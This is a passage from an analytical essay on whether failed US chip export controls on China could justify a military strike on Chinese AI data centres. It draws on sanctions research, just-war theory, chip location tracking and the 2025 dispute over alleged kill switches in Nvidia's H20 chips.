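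### How often force has followed sanctions

*Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (Lektzian and Sprecher, 2007) used data from 1948 to 1998 and found that military force became significantly more likely after economic sanctions, and that democracies were especially likely to enter a militarised dispute with a country they had sanctioned. Such disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

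One explanation for why sanctions can lead to military force is that elected leaders find it hard to back down. Voters punish a leader who makes a public challenge and then retreats, a penalty that political scientists call audience costs. But the leader also wants to limit what the sanctions cost businesses at home. The target may take this as a sign of weak resolve and hold out, so that neither side backs down. So far, American chip policy does not fit this explanation very well. Fear of looking weak did not stop President Trump from relaxing the controls twice in 2025.

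Venteicher (2009) found in a doctoral dissertation, *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, that 183 of 639 sanctions (29 percent) between 1971 and 2000 were followed within a year by a militarised dispute in which the sanctioning state challenged the target. That share changed greatly after the Cold War.

| | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 198 | 441 |
| Share followed by a militarised dispute within a year | 47% | 21% |
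| Militarised disputes | 598 | 317 |
| Share preceded by sanctions within a year | 10% | 40% |

Governments were imposing sanctions about four times as often in the 1990s, so any one sanction became a poorer predictor of force. But governments that used or threatened force had more often tried sanctions first. Venteicher attributes this partly to changing norms, with states coming to expect economic pressure before violence. He notes that the sanctions on Iraq may have served to justify the war of 1991. This somewhat supports the idea that denying a rival chips prepares opinion for an attack, since a government would have little reason to impose sanctions as a formality if nobody cared whether they came before force.

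The 29 percent figure is far higher than the ordinary risk. Venteicher's statistical models covered 915 disputes in about 132,000 observations, each of one pair of countries in one year, a rate of less than 1 percent. But governments sanction countries they are already quarrelling with, and the worst quarrels are the most likely to lead to both sanctions and force.

Suppose there are 100 severe disputes and 900 mild ones. Governments impose sanctions in 80 percent of the severe disputes and 10 percent of the mild ones. Half of the severe disputes and 2 percent of the mild ones lead to force, with or without sanctions. Force would then follow about 25 percent of the disputes with sanctions and about 3 percent of those without. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that sanctions multiplied the risk by about eight.

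Lektzian and Sprecher knew of this problem, so one of their models first estimates which countries attract sanctions and then, allowing for that, estimates how likely force is. To work well, the model needs a factor that makes sanctions more likely without making force more likely. Such factors are scarce because most things that sour relations raise the likelihood of both. Drury and Park (2004), in *MIDs, Economic Sanctions, and Trade*, treat sanctions as a sign of a more severe dispute. Venteicher similarly argues that a government that cares more about an issue is more willing to escalate at every stage. He also reviews contrary evidence, including a 1997 study by Clifton Morgan and Valerie Schwebach in which sanctions made conflict slightly less likely, though the effect was too weak to rely on.

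Governments often threaten sanctions before imposing them, and this further narrows the set of countries that are sanctioned. Daniel Drezner, whose figures Venteicher cites, found that American threats between 1975 and 1994 succeeded in 56 percent of trade cases and 92 percent of environmental ones. Because countries that give in to a threat avoid the sanction, those that are sanctioned are unusually stubborn, and were probably more likely to end up fighting anyway.

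Chip controls also differ from most of the cases in these datasets, so the 29 percent figure is not a reliable guide to China. Scholars usually define a sanction as a measure meant to change the target's behaviour, but the October 2022 rules contained no demand that Beijing could meet to have them lifted.

*Sanctioning violence* (2011) comes closer to testing whether denial changes what other people will accept. It covers pairs of states from 1914 to 2000 and finds that countries that had no part in the sanctions were more likely to start a militarised dispute with a sanctioned state, particularly when a large democracy had imposed the sanctions. The researchers think that sanctioning a state lowers the prohibitions on using violence against it. That could be right, but two other possible explanations have little to do with legitimacy. A state that invades its neighbours will attract both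 sanctions from distant powers and attacks from nearby ones, and sanctions may also weaken a country enough to tempt its enemies.

These studies all count disputes, and none measures what people find acceptable, which a survey experiment could do. Researchers would give several thousand people the same account of a Chinese training run, tell a random half of them that export controls had already failed, and compare support for a strike. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks used this method in 2013 to study strikes on a hypothetical country's nuclear sites, and found that British and American support was more than ten percentage points lower when they described the country as a democracy. An experiment on AI would need a third group, told that Washington had licensed some of the chips.

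### Controls as a substitute for force

The sanctions studies assume that a government imposes sanctions to make another state change its policy. Chip controls have more in common with containment. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) examines containment with a mathematical model and two historical cases. It starts from Fearon's account of why a declining state may fight a rising one. Sanctions can slow the rise enough to make fighting unnecessary.

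Suppose a government expects its bargaining position to fall by 30 points over the next year but would lose only 10 by going to war now. It then has a motive to fight. If sanctions hold the loss to 5 points a year, the government loses less by waiting another year than by fighting, and it can make the same comparison again next year. On this account, the US would have less reason to attack Chinese data centres if it could slow China's AI by refusing to sell chips.

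The result depends on how severe the sanctions are. According to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, a summary for general readers, the model requires sanctions that hurt both economies and shift military power towards the state imposing them. If they are too weak, power keeps shifting towards the target. If they are too severe, the target may arm faster or attack before they take effect. One of the historical cases is the American embargo on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iran could not get parts for its Western equipment. By the end, only 12 of its 500 helicopters worked. This shows that an embargo can cripple an army. It is much weaker evidence that the embargo prevented a war between Iran and the United States, because we cannot know whether they would have fought without it, and the United States bombed Iran after decades of further sanctions.

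The usual example of overly severe sanctions is Japan in 1941. Kavakli notes in *Sanctions and Conflict* that many scholars see Pearl Harbor as a response to the Western oil embargo, which left Japan's rulers choosing between permanent paralysis and a desperate military plan. He thinks a full trade embargo on China could have a similar effect. Chip controls are far milder. Most of the Chinese economy runs without H200 chips, and only a government convinced that AI would decide its future would regard the chips as Japan regarded oil.

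McCormack and Pascoe also change what should count as failure. If sanctions are meant to preserve a balance of power, they should be judged against what would have happened without them. The controls could be working even while China catches up, if it would have caught up sooner with free access to chips.

The delay that chip controls create is temporary, however. Kavakli describes how Germany and Japan, after watching the League of Nations sanction Italy in 1935, worked to make themselves less vulnerable to sanctions. China is doing the same by building chip factories. If Washington makes no particular use of the delay, the fear of being overtaken will return when the controls stop working. The controls will then have postponed the temptation to attack, which has some value, without removing it.

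### Last resort

Just-war theory, the tradition of moral argument about when and how states may fight, usually sets six conditions for going to war: a just cause, a right intention, a legitimate authority, a reasonable chance of success, harm in proportion to the good achieved, and last resort. Failed export controls are relevant mainly to whether an attack would be a last resort.

Nobody could ever meet the condition of last resort if it were taken literally. The American philosopher Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revived just war theory, pointed out when discussing the 1991 Gulf War that there is always another diplomatic note to send or meeting to hold. Most writers therefore ask whether a government has tried the reasonable alternatives or had good grounds for ruling them out.

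Under that test, an advocate of attack could fairly cite the controls, but they are only one of several alternatives to an attack. Washington could also tighten the controls, negotiate a joint slowdown, offer inspections of its own laboratories in exchange for access to Chinese ones, copy the Chinese system, or make its own industry resilient enough to live with a close rival. By December 2026 it had tried few of these seriously, and its dialogue on AI with Beijing was a few months old.

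Other philosophers think what a government has already tried matters less than this suggests. They treat last resort as part of a necessity requirement, under which force is wrong if a less harmful option would work about as well from now on. Past failures then matter only as evidence of whether such an option would work. The failure of customs checks to stop smugglers is good evidence about customs checks but very weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept inspectors.

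Some critics would abolish the principle of last resort. Eamon Aloyo argued in 2015 that it can oblige a government to begin with measures that harm more innocent people than a war would. Broad sanctions that ruin a country's hospitals are an example. The objection has little force against chip controls, because a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips loses time and money, which does not cause hunger.

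Delay can make an attack harder to justify. In the strike model published earlier in 2026, attacks on chip factories work best early, so a government that first exhausted every alternative might find that an attack had become nearly useless. The attack would then fail the test of a reasonable chance of success. Someone who wanted a strike could use this to argue for acting sooner, but an early strike would lack most of its justification because the evidence that a project is dangerous is weakest at the start.

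A state that has tried every alternative to an attack still needs a just cause. Walzer allows a state to strike first under three conditions: its enemy manifestly intends to injure it, the enemy's active preparations make that intent a real danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. A training run close to superintelligence might meet the third condition. It would meet the first only if Beijing had shown that it meant to use the system against the United States, and the history of American chip licensing is irrelevant to whether it has.

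Failed sanctions have been part of a case for force before. Soon after the Cold War, Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, suggested that the UN ban non-nuclear states from developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Security Council would impose strict sanctions on violators and, if those had no effect, send a UN force to destroy the factories and stocks. The breach of an international ban would justify the attack, and the Council would authorise it. The failure of sanctions would only determine when it could begin. American chip controls have neither an international ban nor Security Council authority behind them.

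The UN Charter lets the Security Council use force when it considers that peaceful measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so the Council may skip sanctions it expects to fail. The Charter does not give this permission to a government acting alone, whether or not its sanctions have failed.

### What relaxed controls do to a claim of emergency

If the US government declared an emergency to justify a strike, Hartung or any other critic could challenge it just by pointing out that it had recently been approving chip sales to China and arranging to tax them. Beijing then cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy H200s, according to a Washington Examiner photo caption citing Reuters. Both governments were treating the chips as something to bargain over.

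The American government could say that it had not understood the danger when it approved the exports, or that an unexpected breakthrough had since changed the situation. A new president could blame the previous one. These answers might work at home, especially for members of Congress who had opposed the sales. Allies and neutral states would be harder to convince, because they deal with one American government and would remember that it had approved the exports. The November 2026 rules on renting chips make the American record only somewhat more consistent.

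Controls might also reassure Beijing about American aims. Except when Washington cut off sales entirely, the rules have mostly limited the performance of the chips Chinese companies may buy. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), an anti-smuggling bill, opens with a statement that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI, which implies a desire for foreign customers. A Chinese official could reasonably infer that Washington wants to slow China down but can accept it as a competitor.

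But that inference is unreliable. Sullivan had said in 2022 that the United States wanted as large a lead as possible, and a government that planned to attack eventually would probably also begin by restricting chips. PoliSciData's *Why Economic Sanctions Rarely Signal Resolve* summarises a statistical study which found that sanctions fail as a credible signal, and suggests this is because a government gives up little by imposing them. The study concerned signals of determination, but signals of restraint have the same weakness, since a government gives up little by restricting exports whether or not it means to stop there.

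### Thresholds and tracking

Export rules give advocates of force a threshold to cite, because it is easier to claim that China has crossed a line if American law has already drawn one. But the thresholds in the chip rules are poor guides to danger. They mostly measure the speed of a single chip, which doesn't show what a company is training, and the US government has changed them repeatedly, sometimes for commercial reasons. The November 2026 rule on "significant" amounts of rented compute is closer to what a strategist would want, but that term was written to decide who needs a licence, and a decision to bomb a data centre would need a much stronger basis.

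Tracking chips could supply the intelligence for an attack. The Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced chips to build in a way to check the chips' location. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), supports the bill, arguing that Americans have no idea where their most advanced chips go.

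Dorsey favours estimating a chip's distance by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. This method can confirm that a chip sold to a customer in Malaysia is still in the region, but it can't identify the building. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the method works without government surveillance and would let American companies export more. The same group had urged policymakers to put MAIM into action, so a suspicious reader in Beijing might see the location checks as preparation for sabotage.

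A check that requires chips to respond to an American server would tell Washington most about the customers who follow its rules, and a clandestine project is unlikely to be among them. Smugglers have every reason to block the check, and Huawei's processors would not respond to it.

Better information could also make an attack less likely. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, summarises the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that preventive war requires uncertainty. If a state could watch its rival's build-up perfectly, it could threaten to strike before the build-up gave the rival an advantage, and the rival would not start. Reliable tracking would therefore help to prevent a war begun by mistake. But the argument relies on a believable threat to attack, and location checks on some of the chips provide far less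 than perfect information.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

A location check shows where a chip is, while a remote shut-off would let someone stop it from working. In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government said it suspected Nvidia's chips had a remote shut-off.

China's suspicion of Nvidia's chips drew on American sources. In May 2025 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, and a report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the bill could allow remote kill switches. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited the lawmakers' call for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.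 The regulator did not describe any fault that Chinese engineers had found in an H20.

An Nvidia spokesperson immediately denied that the company's chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, the Associated Press reported (Fortune, 2025). A few days later, Reber, the company's chief security officer, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. It said that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and noted that they run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Outsiders cannot easily check such a denial, because a hidden function can be very hard to find in a chip with billions of transistors.

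Beijing may have had other motives for the summons, which came about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A security scare would help Huawei. The regulator's action was also mild. Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

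Whether or not the H20 can be shut off remotely, a working shut-off would weaken the distinction between refusing to sell chips and breaking into a rival's systems. If the contract disclosed the switch and said when Nvidia or the US government could use it, turning off a diverted chip would resemble cancelling a software licence. If the buyer had not been told about the switch, using it would be sabotage that the seller had prepared in advance. Many cases would fall in between, such as Washington using a disclosed switch during a crisis against customers who had broken no rule. Officials used to disabling chips as routine enforcement might see a cyberattack on a cluster of Chinese-made chips as another way of doing the same thing.

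A remote off switch would also make bombing harder to defend, because a government that could shut down a cluster's chips remotely could hardly claim that missiles were its last resort. This applies only to chips with the switch, and Chinese buyers who feared one would have a strong reason to choose Huawei. Each such purchase would add computing power that could be stopped only by harsher means.

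### How Beijing describes the controls

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold their country down. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said in October 2022 that Washington was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". The internet regulator used narrower language in the Nvidia case, speaking of protecting Chinese users and citing three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data.

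So far Beijing's open retaliation for the controls has been mostly economic. By May 2025 it had banned exports of critical minerals and rare earths, according to the Cairo Review. The CSIS essay says China controls 98 percent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 percent of rare earths. It also says Beijing later imposed further mineral controls and then withdrew them. Responding with its own export controls keeps the dispute within trade policy and gives China something to offer in a negotiation.

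Calling economic pressure aggression does not commit a government to war. In April 2009, according to a report quoted by Venteicher, North Korea said it would consider any sanctions over its rocket launch a declaration of war. More sanctions followed without a war. But when Japan declared war in December 1941, it complained that its enemies had threatened the empire's existence by cutting off trade. Japanese leaders repeated the argument at their trial in Tokyo after the war. A majority of the judges rejected it, holding that the embargo had been a justified attempt to turn Japan away from aggression it had already begun.

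That ruling would not help China much if it attacked first, since the controls are not an armed attack. It would not fully support Washington either. The judges excused the embargo because Japan was already at war in China, whereas the companies American rules now bar from buying chips mostly train commercial models. Neutral governments might think China had a real grievance and still condemn it for using force.

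The Cairo Review warns that China might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. Chinese officials could then argue that they had tried every peaceful means of getting equal access to compute and that force was their last resort. China has complained to the World Trade Organization, restricted mineral exports and negotiated with two American presidents, but the controls remain. If the United States had already argued that failed export controls entitled it to bomb a data centre, it would have trouble explaining why failed trade complaints did not entitle China to blockade Taiwan.
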